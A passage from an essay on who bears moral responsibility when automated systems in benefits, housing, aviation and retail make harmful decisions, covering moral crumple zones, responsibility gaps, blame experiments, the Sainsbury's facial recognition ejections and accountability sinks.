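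Staff who enter facts also have a duty to enter them accurately. This is harder when an assessor is sure that true answers will get an older woman too little help, and that exaggerating her disability would get her the care she needs. But the money comes from a limited budget that other people are waiting for, and the assessor may be wrong about how much care the woman needs. False answers would also make the algorithm appear to work. Reporting the problem is better if anyone acts on reports. If the department ignores them and the woman is in danger, it is less clear that the assessor should keep her answers strictly accurate.

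A worker who knows of an error should tell both the affected person, who may be able to request a review, and someone with the authority to correct it. She can do this even if she has little control over the decision, and a manager who has received a clear report can no longer say that he didn't know.

The remaining duty is to refuse to take part when the harm is grave, the worker has good reason to think the result is wrong, and her taking part would contribute to the harm. This is the most demanding of these duties because she could lose her livelihood, but it will not arise for most of the system's refusals and reductions.

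### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose Ruth works at the counter of a city benefits office, where a system has reduced a widower's heating allowance by $30 a month. Her job is to hand him the letter telling him so. She knows of no mistake and can't change the amount. If she refused, she would lose her job and a colleague would hand him the letter instead. Ruth is not responsible for the reduction, but she owes the widower a truthful account of who decided it and how he can challenge it.

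Suppose Ruth sees that the system has counted his wife's income, although his wife died in March. She still can't restore the allowance, and giving up her job over $30 would help nobody. But if she says nothing, she is responsible for staying silent. She should tell him about the mistake and report it to her supervisor. If she only suspects a mistake, perhaps because three widowers came in with similar letters that week, she should at least ask someone to check.

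Next, suppose the mistake is the same but the letter concerns the supplement that pays for his breathing machine's electricity. The electricity will be cut off tonight if Ruth confirms the change on her screen, and an ordinary error report would take two weeks. She should refuse to confirm the change and phone whoever can stop it, bypassing her supervisor if necessary. Severity matters even if she has not noticed a mistake, because she should look much harder for one before cutting off a breathing machine than before handing over a letter about $30.

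What Ruth would lose by refusing affects how much anyone can demand of her. If she risked only a reprimand, she would have no excuse for confirming the change. Losing her job is much worse, especially if she has children to support, and people may reasonably disagree about how much of that loss she must bear for a stranger. With a life at stake, I would still need a strong argument to accept that she may confirm the change, and she has to at least make the phone call.

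If Ruth confirms the change, she contributes to the harm. The supply would have stopped anyway, because the colleague at the next desk was willing to confirm it, but that does not excuse her. Kiener's treatment of backup causes supports this. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist stands ready to make a man perform some act, but the man does it unprompted. The man is responsible for the act, not the neuroscientist, who never intervened. If Ruth confirms the change herself, her colleague is in the same position as the neuroscientist.

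Whether another clerk would confirm the change affects what the clerk's refusal would achieve, and so how much she should give up for it. If she is the only clerk who can confirm it, refusing keeps the machine running. If someone else will confirm it a minute later, the phone call matters more than the refusal. But if every clerk confirms the change because another clerk would do it anyway, the electricity goes off, even though they could have kept it on by all refusing.

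### Many hands

Even if Ruth does everything right, other people may have wronged the widower. Someone may have failed to pass on the death record, and someone else may have designed a system that stops a supply without checking for medical equipment. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult to say which of them is morally responsible. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) is the classic account of this "problem of many hands".

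Thompson rejected two usual answers to the question of who is responsible, one based on officials' positions in the hierarchy and the other holding the whole group responsible. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether they had acted voluntarily. In a later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he objected that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

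He advises describing the failure more narrowly. Investigators may be unable to name one person who caused a vast oil spill, but still able to find who skipped a safety precaution at the well. A manager also doesn't have to foresee the particular mistake to be responsible, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them. The head of Ruth's office could have predicted that death records sometimes arrive late, though not this widower's letter.

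Thompson's approach rules out answers such as "made by government" to the question of who decided to remove the Australian override. He makes a similar complaint about the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission chose not to blame individuals, and its report listed failures without saying whose they were, so reformers could not tell which jobs to redesign.

Thompson admits that his method has limits. The damage from a large failure can exceed all that the individuals involved could fairly answer for. He also notes that people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while people with the power may not have known. Relaying staff are often the ones who know and their managers the ones with the power, so it is very important that errors get reported. Thompson wants organisations to name people who must watch for such defects and correct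 them.

In many-hands cases, several people may be responsible, but it is hard to work out each person's share. The handbook chapter gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ship's design was poor. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, however thorough the investigation.

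### The responsibility gap and its critics

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Some machines learn while in use, so their makers and operators can't predict what they will do. He argued that these people can't be responsible for the machine's behaviour, because responsibility requires knowledge and control. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one is responsible. One of his examples was a lift system that learned to shorten waiting times. Its makers might prove that it would improve in the long run, but they couldn't predict where it would send a lift on a given morning.

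*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Neither the developer nor the user can foresee everything an agent will do, since it may make errors or follow instructions inserted by a third party. The argument also assumes that the machine itself can't be responsible. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disputes this, but blaming a benefits system would do little to help the widower.

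Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think Matthias described only one of several gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | An example from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who fairly deserves blame | A crash involving automated driving that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
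| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to a public forum | A government that relies on private companies' AI systems to make decisions |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers or managers who look only at a system's technical benefits |

An employee who can't explain a score to an applicant faces a gap in moral accountability even if someone at the vendor clearly deserves blame, because finding that person would not give the employee an explanation to pass on. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machine learning.

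Sceptics doubt that the gap in blame is real or that it matters. Daniel Tigard takes the first view in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* restates his argument, if the harm can be traced to a human, that person is responsible, and if it can't, the demand to hold someone responsible was mistaken and there is no gap. The second part is less convincing for public services, because a woman who wrongly loses her benefits is entitled to an answer from the city even if no official deserves blame.

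The handbook chapter argues that commanders who deploy an autonomous weapon are responsible for a risk they chose to take, like the driver with epilepsy. They can't control each shot, but they know that the weapon may kill civilians and decide to use it anyway. The same reasoning applies to a deployer that lets a system decide cases knowing that some results will be wrong, but not to staff who only relay the decisions and had no say in deploying the system. The chapter concedes that there may be no one responsible for harm that was unforeseeable.

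Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks they need not worry us much, because makers and operators who were negligent, reckless or malicious are still to blame and so have a reason to be careful. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a lack of responsibility is by definition a problem, just as a calamity is by definition bad. But a definition can't show how serious the problem is. Champagne argues more convincingly that developers can't take precautions against the choices of a truly autonomous robot. However, he means a machine whose choices are no longer causally tied to its makers, and a tenant score or a home care algorithm is nothing like that.

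### What a learned model changes

Suppose two cities use systems to stop benefit payments. In the first, an official wrote a rule that stops payments to anyone with more than $5,000 in savings and forgot that people save for funerals. In the second, a vendor trained a model on ten years of fraud investigations, and the model uses several hundred facts about each person. Both systems wrongly stop payments to the same woman, who has saved $6,000 for her burial.

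The official in the first city could have worked out beforehand what the rule would do to her. Anyone who reads the rule can see why she lost her money, and records will usually show who approved it. In the second city, nobody decided that people like her should lose their benefits. The developers chose the data and the training method, but training produced the model's weights. They could not have predicted her result without running the model and may be unable to explain it afterwards, so ignorance is a much better excuse for them than for the official.

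If the model keeps learning from new cases, the excuse is stronger still, because the version that stopped her payments may differ from the one the vendor tested. Matthias's argument is persuasive mainly because of systems like this. The SafeRent Score and the Australian algorithm also used statistics, but neither updated itself between applicants. SafeRent's modellers knew which factors the score used and could see that a housing voucher was not among them.

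Even with a learned model, the excuse applies only to the individual result, not to the decision to use the model. Before the second city starts using it, the vendor can run it on cases that investigators have already settled and measure what share of honest people it flags. If the share is 3%, the city knows roughly how many people it will wrongly cut off, though not who they are. It can then choose whether to let its clerks restore payments. An official who forbids this is responsible for leaving those people without a remedy, even if no one could have foreseen that this woman would be one of them.

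Fixed rules can also surprise people. A benefits system may contain thousands of rules that different officials added over decades, and two of those rules may combine to produce a result that none of the officials imagined. Someone with enough time can still trace that result back through the rules, but tracing a large model's result may be impossible.

Some failures would escape any reasonable test, and there may be nobody to blame when they harm the first few people. Once a clerk or an assessor notices the pattern and reports it to someone who can change the system, the deployer can foresee further cases and can be blamed for them.

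## The moral crumple zone: blame that falls on the nearest worker

A deployer that knowingly lets a system make mistakes may deserve most of the blame for them, but people often blame the worker they can see. The anthropologist Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to shield the driver from the full force. In a moral crumple zone, a person with only limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

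Elish examines how the press, the public and official reports assign blame, rather than theories of legal liability. She does not claim that the blamed workers did nothing wrong. In her two main cases, a nuclear accident and a plane crash, the operators made serious mistakes.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling water. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup water couldn't get in because someone had forgotten to reopen the valves after a test two days earlier.

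Nothing in the control room showed that those valves were shut. The operators also had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

The operators controlled the pumps, but other people had decided almost everything else. Designers had chosen what the control room displayed. Managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing about the clogged pipe for weeks, and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Regulators had paid little attention to valve maintenance at nuclear plants.

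Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but still concluded that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. In a television documentary twenty years later, a journalist said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. That may be true, but the control room was also part of the equipment, and it misled the operators.

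### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to France crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The A330's pilots steer through a computer, which normally blocks any movement that would make the plane stall. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air too steeply and lose lift. That night, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without a reliable airspeed reading, so the computer handed control to the pilots and turned off its stall protection.

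One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to push it down. Elish accepts that the crew should have had the knowledge and the time to do so. But the cockpit's design made the mistake harder to notice. One pilot was pushing his control stick forward while the other pulled his back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. Once the nose had risen to an extreme angle, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

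Airbus already knew that these tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. French investigators listed the crew's responses and training among the causes, along with the cockpit's feedback to the pilots. American news reports focused on the pilots, and CNN mentioned the tubes' known fault only in the second half of its story.

The technology received little blame partly because of how autopilots are certified. An autopilot counts as working correctly if, when it can't continue, it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 met that standard, so officially only the crew could have failed. American aviation law also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. But pilots who mostly watch a computer lose practice, and people are bad at taking over suddenly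 in an emergency. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where they monitored more than they steered.

Elish objects that control of planes has moved to the computer and its makers while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. She is not arguing for less automation, which she agrees has made flying much safer.

### When the blame is out of proportion

A worker is a moral crumple zone only if she had little control over what went wrong, the failure began somewhere else, and people blame her more than her part in it deserves. The last condition is usually the hardest to judge, because most of the operators in these cases did make a mistake.

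In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The published version of Elish's paper, which she first posted in April 2016, opens with this crash. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video showed her looking down until just before the impact. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of seeking charges against the driver.

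Two months after the crash, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking would probably have stopped it in time but was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The police believed the driver had been streaming a television show. If so, she deserves a good deal of blame, but so does Uber, which switched off the automatic braking and relied on her to notice everything the software missed.

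Sometimes the operator escapes blame altogether. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine could deliver a dose and then display an error suggesting it had not, so the technician would give another. A New York Times headline in 1986 attributed a fatal dose to a "computer mistake", and the manufacturer faced many lawsuits.

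Elish suggests several reasons why the technicians were not blamed. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The machine had plainly failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the reactor and the aircraft had largely worked as designed. The technicians also had no way to know anything was wrong, except when patients said they were in pain.

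People may still blame relaying staff, even though they are more like those technicians than like the pilots. Months of investigation helped clear the technicians. When a system refuses someone a benefit, there is usually no investigation, and the applicant has to decide on the spot whose fault it is, with only the clerk in front of him.

### What carries over to staff who only relay a decision

The operators at Three Mile Island could have left the pumps running, and the pilots could have lowered the nose. A clerk who hands over a refusal can't improve the result, however skilled she is. An accusation that she caused it is therefore false, while the same accusation against the pilots was partly true.

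People still direct their anger at the worker who relays a decision, even if she didn't make it. An applicant who shouts at a leasing agent probably doesn't know whether she made the decision, and she may not be allowed to tell him. Her employer may discipline her over the complaint that follows, perhaps for her tone or for taking too long to handle it. Staff with a professional licence, such as nurses and clinical assessors, can lose standing among colleagues and patients who assume they made any decision that bears their name.

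A wrongly reduced care package seldom gets the front-page coverage of a reactor accident, and reporters rarely name the worker who relayed the decision. The legal position also differs, because aviation law names the pilot as the final authority, while no one regards a call-centre agent as the final authority on a credit score. When Mary Louis sued over her rejected application, she sued two companies and no employee.

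A deployer defending its system therefore can't just say that the worker decided badly. It has to find something she did control, such as the answers she typed in. Australia's health department, for example, responded to complaints about its home care algorithm by stressing that the result depended on what assessors entered. Records of what staff entered and when can therefore protect them, if they can get access to the records.

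Clinicians who work with AI fall between staff who make decisions and staff who only relay them. People who write about medical AI worry that doctors will become "liability sinks" who absorb the legal claims when a system's advice harms a patient. A doctor who signs off on a recommendation is licensed, insured and easy to identify, and the patient has met her. She may have had a few minutes to check the output of a model she can't inspect. If she follows bad advice, a lawyer can say that she should have used her own judgement, and if she rejects good advice, that she ignored a warning.

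The doctor can at least disagree, so she has more control than staff who only relay the decision or a nurse who has to follow a triage score, and she can fairly bear more of the blame. A liability sink differs from an accountability sink, where the complaint never reaches anyone who has to answer for the decision.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Elish chose accidents that fit her idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Experiments can test whether people shift blame towards the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with about 1,800 participants recruited online. They read about a two-member bank team that made a mistake while processing loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants. For half of the participants, the team was two people, and for the other half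 it was a person and an AI system. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused the mistake.

Participants then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the human employee. In some versions the employee was a stranger, and in others participants imagined themselves in the job. The last column gives the size of the difference in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

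| Experiment | Participants | Employee judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | 302 | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2: falsified finances | 602 in both versions | Someone else | about 65 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2: filing error | 602 in both versions | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3: unaffordable loans | 296 | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
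| 4: discrimination | 601 in both versions | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4: discrimination | 601 in both versions | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The human got more of the responsibility with an AI partner every time, and the seriousness of the mistake made little difference. But in the first experiment, people paired with an AI still put slightly less than half of the responsibility on themselves. They put even less on themselves when the partner was a colleague, perhaps because a colleague is easier to blame.

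Nyilasy and colleagues think the explanation is autonomy. People see an AI system as working within limits others have set, so they assume that the human was the one free to question or overrule it. In the second experiment, participants rated the human as more autonomous with an AI partner, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference in responsibility. But participants gave these ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying a judgement they had already made.

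In several earlier studies that Nyilasy and colleagues cite, by contrast, people readily blamed an algorithm after an error, sometimes more than they blamed a person for the same error. The team attributes the difference to how the studies presented the human and the algorithm. The earlier ones treated them as separate, while the team's own described them as partners sharing a task. This is plausible, but the team's four experiments did not compare the two arrangements directly, and the team had not registered its predictions in advance.

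Another weakness of the scale is that participants had to split responsibility between the employee and the partner, so they could not record any blame for the deployer, the bank that set up the team.

In the drone-monitoring experiment by Faas and colleagues, people with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash. The experiment measured how people felt after making choices themselves. The 274 participants watched ten videos of drone flights, and whenever a drone got into trouble, six possible actions appeared on the screen. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the last flight every action led to a crash, so everyone had a failure to judge.

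The researchers give no effect size for the drop in responsibility, but a standard conversion of their test statistic suggests that the number of actions explained about 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers, a large share for this kind of experiment. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six, so felt responsibility seems to have depended on whether people had any choice, not on how much they had.

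Participants' ratings of how responsible the AI's developer was did not differ significantly between the groups, so those who felt less responsible for the crash did not hold the developer more responsible instead. If staff who relay decisions react in the same way, taking away their discretion could mean that fewer people feel responsible for the decision.

People working with an AI took on more responsibility in the bank stories and less in the drone task. Perceived choice could explain the difference. The bank employee seemed free to overrule her partner, while the drone monitor, who had one button, could see that she had little choice.

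The single-action group is the closest either experiment comes to relaying, but nobody in it had to tell another person bad news, and the AI had always left the correct action available until the final flight. The bank stories are less like relaying because the employee shared the work of deciding. They may still help explain the public's reaction, because an applicant who doesn't know that the clerk can't change a refusal is likely to assume that she can. If autonomy is the right explanation, a clerk who says plainly that she can't change the result should attract less blame, although neither team tested this.

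### The shoppers whom Sainsbury's removed by mistake

The British supermarket chain Sainsbury's uses Facewatch's facial recognition service. Cameras compare customers' faces with a watchlist of people shops have linked to theft or aggression, and the software alerts staff when it finds a match. Sainsbury's says that a trained manager reviews every match before anyone acts on it. These managers can decide to do nothing, so they do more than relay the system's output. Their case is therefore a useful test of whether blaming staff is sometimes correct.

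In January 2026, two managers and a security guard surrounded Warren Rajah, a 42-year-old tech worker, in an aisle of a store in south London. They told him the facial recognition system had flagged him, and they made him leave. According to Paul, in *Sainsbury's apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket*, they pointed him to a sign about Facewatch and did not say what he had supposedly done. Facewatch then checked his identity and found that he was not on its watchlist and had never set off an alert. Sainsbury's apologised and said staff had approached the wrong person. Rajah wanted a personal apology from the store manager.

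If this account is right, the failure began with the managers, not with a software error. They could have checked the alert against the man in front of them. The blame matched what they had done, so they were not a moral crumple zone.

Facewatch went further, according to GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store*. The company said that its system "did not play any part" in the approach to Rajah, and it sent him back to Sainsbury's for answers. That can't be quite right, because Sainsbury's told Asian Trader that Facewatch had detected a real offender entering the store. Without that alert, the managers would have had no reason to look for anyone.

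Two more cases followed at other branches. On 6 August, managers at the East Dulwich store refused to serve Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, because of an incident "earlier in the week", and Sainsbury's again called it human error. But LBC's *Sainsbury's suspends facial recognition technology at south London branch* reported that Arnold looked back from the entrance and saw his face circled in red on a monitor. This is hard to reconcile with the companies' claim that the software had identified someone else, though the circle doesn't prove that the software had matched him to the watchlist.

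On 7 November, Sainsbury's staff in Bromley escorted out Monia Indge, a former teacher with terminal cancer, and banned her from all of the chain's stores. Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reported that they had confused her with someone the facial recognition system had flagged. Facewatch said its system had correctly identified a known shoplifter, according to Head Topics' *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Error Bans Terminal Cancer Patient for Life*. It promised more training and said it would look for gaps in how managers verify alerts.

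One such mistake could be a careless manager's fault, but when staff at three branches make the same mistake within about ten months, the procedure is a more likely cause. Part of the problem may be that alerts can stay on staff devices for up to an hour, as Sainsbury's confirmed in IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure*. A manager who opens an alert after forty minutes has to work out which shopper it refers to, and that person may have already left.

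Sainsbury's answers criticism by citing Facewatch's 99.98% accuracy rate. According to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*, the figure covers two algorithms and a human check, but nothing that happens after the alert reaches a shop worker's device. If staff then throw out the wrong customer, the accuracy rate stays the same. The certification rules for autopilots similarly separated the machine from everything people did in response to it.

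Three known mistakes at Sainsbury's are very few compared with the 297,433 alerts Facewatch sent British retailers in the first half of 2026. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because most people who leave a shop in embarrassment don't go to the press. In TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*, other shoppers described false accusations at Home Bargains and Budgens and said it was unclear who was to blame.

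"Human error" also means something different for each company. The managers work for Sainsbury's, so their error is the company's own, and it apologised to all three shoppers and offered two of them £150. For Facewatch, "human error" means that the whole problem lies with a customer's staff. Sainsbury's switched the system off in East Dulwich while it retrained the store's employees, but TechRadar's *Sainsbury’s 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper* reported in October that live alerts had resumed. Sainsbury's also kept its plan to extend the system to about 150 more stores by Christmas, all of which will depend on the same check by staff.

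The managers are therefore only partly to blame. They picked out the wrong people, but somebody else chose how long an alert stays live, how much training managers get and how many stores to add before the check works reliably.

### Whether the concept excuses negligence

Careless people will have an excuse if every worker near a machine can call herself a moral crumple zone. Fraser Sampson, a former UK commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, makes a version of this objection in *Is tech blaming making facial recognition a victim of its own success?* He argues that wrong results in facial recognition are very rare and that the error is "invariably" human, because the software only suggests a match and a person decides what to do about it. He warns that "scapegoating the bots" will absolve people who don't deserve it, particularly in public bodies such as the police.

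Sampson is a non-executive director of Facewatch, which gains if the public accepts his warning, but the warning is still a good one. An official who says "the computer got it wrong" may be hiding her own failure to look at a photograph, and a police force that blames its software may never ask why its officers trusted it.

His "invariably" is much weaker. If a product only makes suggestions, then by definition a person makes the final mistake, however poor the suggestions or their presentation. An investigator learns from this who acted last, which she probably knew already. SafeRent used similar reasoning when it argued that landlords made the housing decisions.

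Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents usually come from several causes acting together, and can happen even when each part works as specified. One of their examples is Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing added a subsystem it had already used on a military aircraft but did not tell pilots about important differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. An investigator who looked only at the pilots' last actions would have missed why they were in trouble.

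Kroll and colleagues also say that investigators should generally assume operators acted in good faith on the information they had. This is sensible for preventing the next accident, since workers who expect punishment will hide what happened. It is less suitable for deciding who deserves blame, because some operators do ignore information they have. Elish allows for this, and says outright that the operators at Three Mile Island helped cause the accident and made it worse.

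Blaming one person also doesn't have to reduce the blame anyone else deserves. A manager who removed Rajah without checking can be fully to blame for that, while the company is fully to blame for a procedure that makes such mistakes likely. The excuse works only if blame is a fixed amount to be divided, as it was on the scale used in the bank experiments.

To judge how much blame a worker deserves, it helps to imagine a careful colleague in her place, with the same information, training and time. At Three Mile Island, a careful operator could easily have misjudged the water level, because the only reading available was misleading. In the supermarket, a careful manager would probably have noticed that Rajah was not the man in the alert, unless the store gave her no time to look. A careful clerk who can only relay a refusal would have delivered the same one, though perhaps more kindly, and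 would have spoken up if the letter named the wrong applicant.

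## The accountability sink: decisions for which no one answers

A clerk who delivers a refusal carefully and politely gives no one a reason to blame her. The applicant still wants someone to answer for the refusal, but may be unable to reach anyone who will. The economist Dan Davies calls this problem an "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). An organisation creates one when it moves a decision into a rule or procedure and gives the job of delivering the result to an employee who cannot change it. People complain to that employee, and their complaints go no further.

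One of Davies's examples is an airline passenger who loses his seat to someone with more frequent-flyer points. The gate attendant can't give it back, and when the passenger asks to speak to someone who can, she tells him that company policy doesn't allow it. She relays the airline's decision to him but has no way to pass his response back.

Davies proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", reproduced in *Accountability sinks*, Working Library's reading note on the book. Under this law, people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. "Exactly" is a little too strong, because a minister who approves an irreversible sale can't undo it the next day but should certainly have to explain it. The law gives a sensible result for staff who only relay decisions. The gate attendant is accountable for how she treats the passenger but not for the decision about the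 seat, which someone else should answer for.

### What the organisation stops learning

Davies also thinks a sink harms the organisation that has one. The sink works only if the affected person's reaction has no influence on how the system operates, so the organisation loses the information in that reaction. McCay, in *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"*, traces this part of the argument to Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management. Cybernetics is the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback, as a thermostat does.

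In the reading note's example, a hotel executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest arrives to find that her room isn't ready, and the desk clerk can offer her only a voucher. The executive sees the savings but never hears from the guest, so he has no reason to think he cut too far and may well cut again. One angry guest could be unreasonable, but thirty a week would suggest that the hotel has too few cleaners, and no one is counting the complaints.

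An accountability sink can form without anyone designing it. Davies gives the example of Fox News, which repeatedly broadcast false stories about voting machines in an American election. In his account, no one there seems to have decided to lie. Staff understood that they had to keep the audience, and that led to the broadcasts.

### When the worker takes the anger and no one gives an account

In a moral crumple zone, people blame a worker who had little control, while in an accountability sink nobody answers for the decision. The two can occur together, because blaming a worker doesn't get an explanation from the person who decided. If the passenger shouts at the gate attendant, he has blamed her but still doesn't know why the airline ranks its customers by points or how to object.

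Another of Davies's cases comes close to this. In April 1999, airport staff at Schiphol put 440 ground squirrels through an industrial shredder because the animals had arrived from Beijing without import papers. The order came from the Dutch agriculture ministry. The airline, KLM, later called the order unethical but put part of the blame on its employees for following it, saying that they had acted "formally correctly" but had made an "assessment mistake".

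Davies points out that the only safeguard was a vague hope that the staff would disobey if an order looked grotesque enough, and he doubts that anyone had told them they were expected to. He argues that it is unrealistic to expect people to follow instructions 99 times and then act independently on the hundredth. Some of the workers may still have had a duty to refuse, but an organisation shouldn't rely on that.

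### Agency laundering

A sink is convenient for anyone who would rather not explain a decision. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes how a person or organisation can use a process to hide its own part in a result. In one imagined case, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it herself but doesn't want to face the colleagues who teach it. So she hands the question to a committee that she knows will vote for abolition, and afterwards says the committee decided.

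Their definition has five conditions, all of which must hold. The last column applies them to Metropolitan Management Group's refusal of Mary Louis, which is not one of their own cases.

| Condition | The department chair | Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is morally responsible for some matter | She controls the curriculum | It chose whom to accept as a tenant |
| The agent gives another person or process a part in causing the result | She appoints a committee | It screened all applicants with the SafeRent Score |
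| The agent presents that process as neutral, relevant or reliable | She implies that the members will weigh the evidence | It treated a low score as reason enough to refuse |
| This obscures how much the agent itself caused | The committee appears to have decided | Its employee wrote that it could not override the outcome |
| The agent therefore fails to account for what happened | She never gives her reasons | Nobody told Louis why it took no appeals |

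The case fits well but not perfectly, because Metropolitan later accepted in court that it used the score in its decisions. It therefore obscured its role mainly while Louis was dealing with the front office.

Delegating a decision is often honest. Rubel and his co-authors vary the story so that the chair appoints a committee because she believes in shared governance, although she can guess how it will vote. She owes her colleagues an explanation for appointing it, and she can give one. In the first version, she can't explain herself without admitting that the committee was a sham.

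The clearest public case of an accountability sink is the Houston school district, which set out in 2012 to dismiss its least effective teachers. It rated teachers with a commercial product that estimated each one's contribution from pupils' test results. Over three years the district removed between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. The formula was a trade secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores. The district also said it would not correct one teacher's score, because it would have to pay to run the whole analysis again and everyone else's score might change. In 2017 a federal court sided with the teachers on due process, the right to a fair procedure.

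Houston had both a sink and agency laundering, but a deployer can have one without the other. Suppose a landlord writes to applicants, "We chose this score, we chose the pass mark, and we never reconsider." He has hidden nothing, so he isn't laundering his agency, but complaints still can't change the decision. The department chair could launder agency without creating a sink if the university had an excellent appeals board.

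Rubel and colleagues also warn that a manufacturer may be laundering its agency when it sells a poorly tested product and then claims a responsibility gap because the product's learning process was too opaque to predict. They leave open whether any real gaps exist.

### Mr D's cancelled visa

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) follows one complaint through Australia's Department of Home Affairs. Mr D, a foreign citizen, lived in Australia with his wife and two children. He applied for a protection visa, the department refused it, and he appealed to a tribunal. Meanwhile he held a bridging visa, which allows someone to stay in the country while their case continues.

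He won at the tribunal, where one division set aside the refusal and sent his application back to the department. Three months later another division, which was dealing with his wife's case, stated that it had no jurisdiction over his because the first division had already decided it. The department's records showed the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason. That misleading entry triggered a fixed rule meant for people who had not made a lawful appeal, and in October 2023 the software automatically and unlawfully cancelled his bridging visa.

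Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. The department replied that Mr D should apply for one. He did, and it rejected the application as invalid, saying he had no undecided application for a longer-term visa. In fact he had one, because the tribunal had sent his longer-term visa application back to the department to reconsider.

He applied again. This time the department refused to issue a new visa, calling the application invalid because nobody had revoked the cancellation. The cancellation was unlawful, and it still stood only because the department hadn't checked information it already held.

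Mr D also complained several times. He and his wife told the department that his employer had suspended him because of the cancellation and that the family had no income. In its replies, the department said that a decision, once made, "cannot be reviewed", and advised against further complaints about the matter. His third application succeeded. The department's feedback unit then told him that his visa status "has been corrected" and that it trusted this resolved things. The family had gone without income for over two months.

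The department did not apologise to Mr D at the time, or tell him about a government scheme that compensates people for defective administration. When the Ombudsman's office asked about compensation, the department answered that he hadn't applied and that details of the scheme were on its website.

Davies's gate attendant has no power over the seat, but someone in this department could have revoked the cancellation on the first day. The staff seem to have answered narrower questions, such as whether a form was valid or a complaint was a repeat, and to have treated the cancellation as settled. Even a lawyer with the right document couldn't get them to look at the cancellation.

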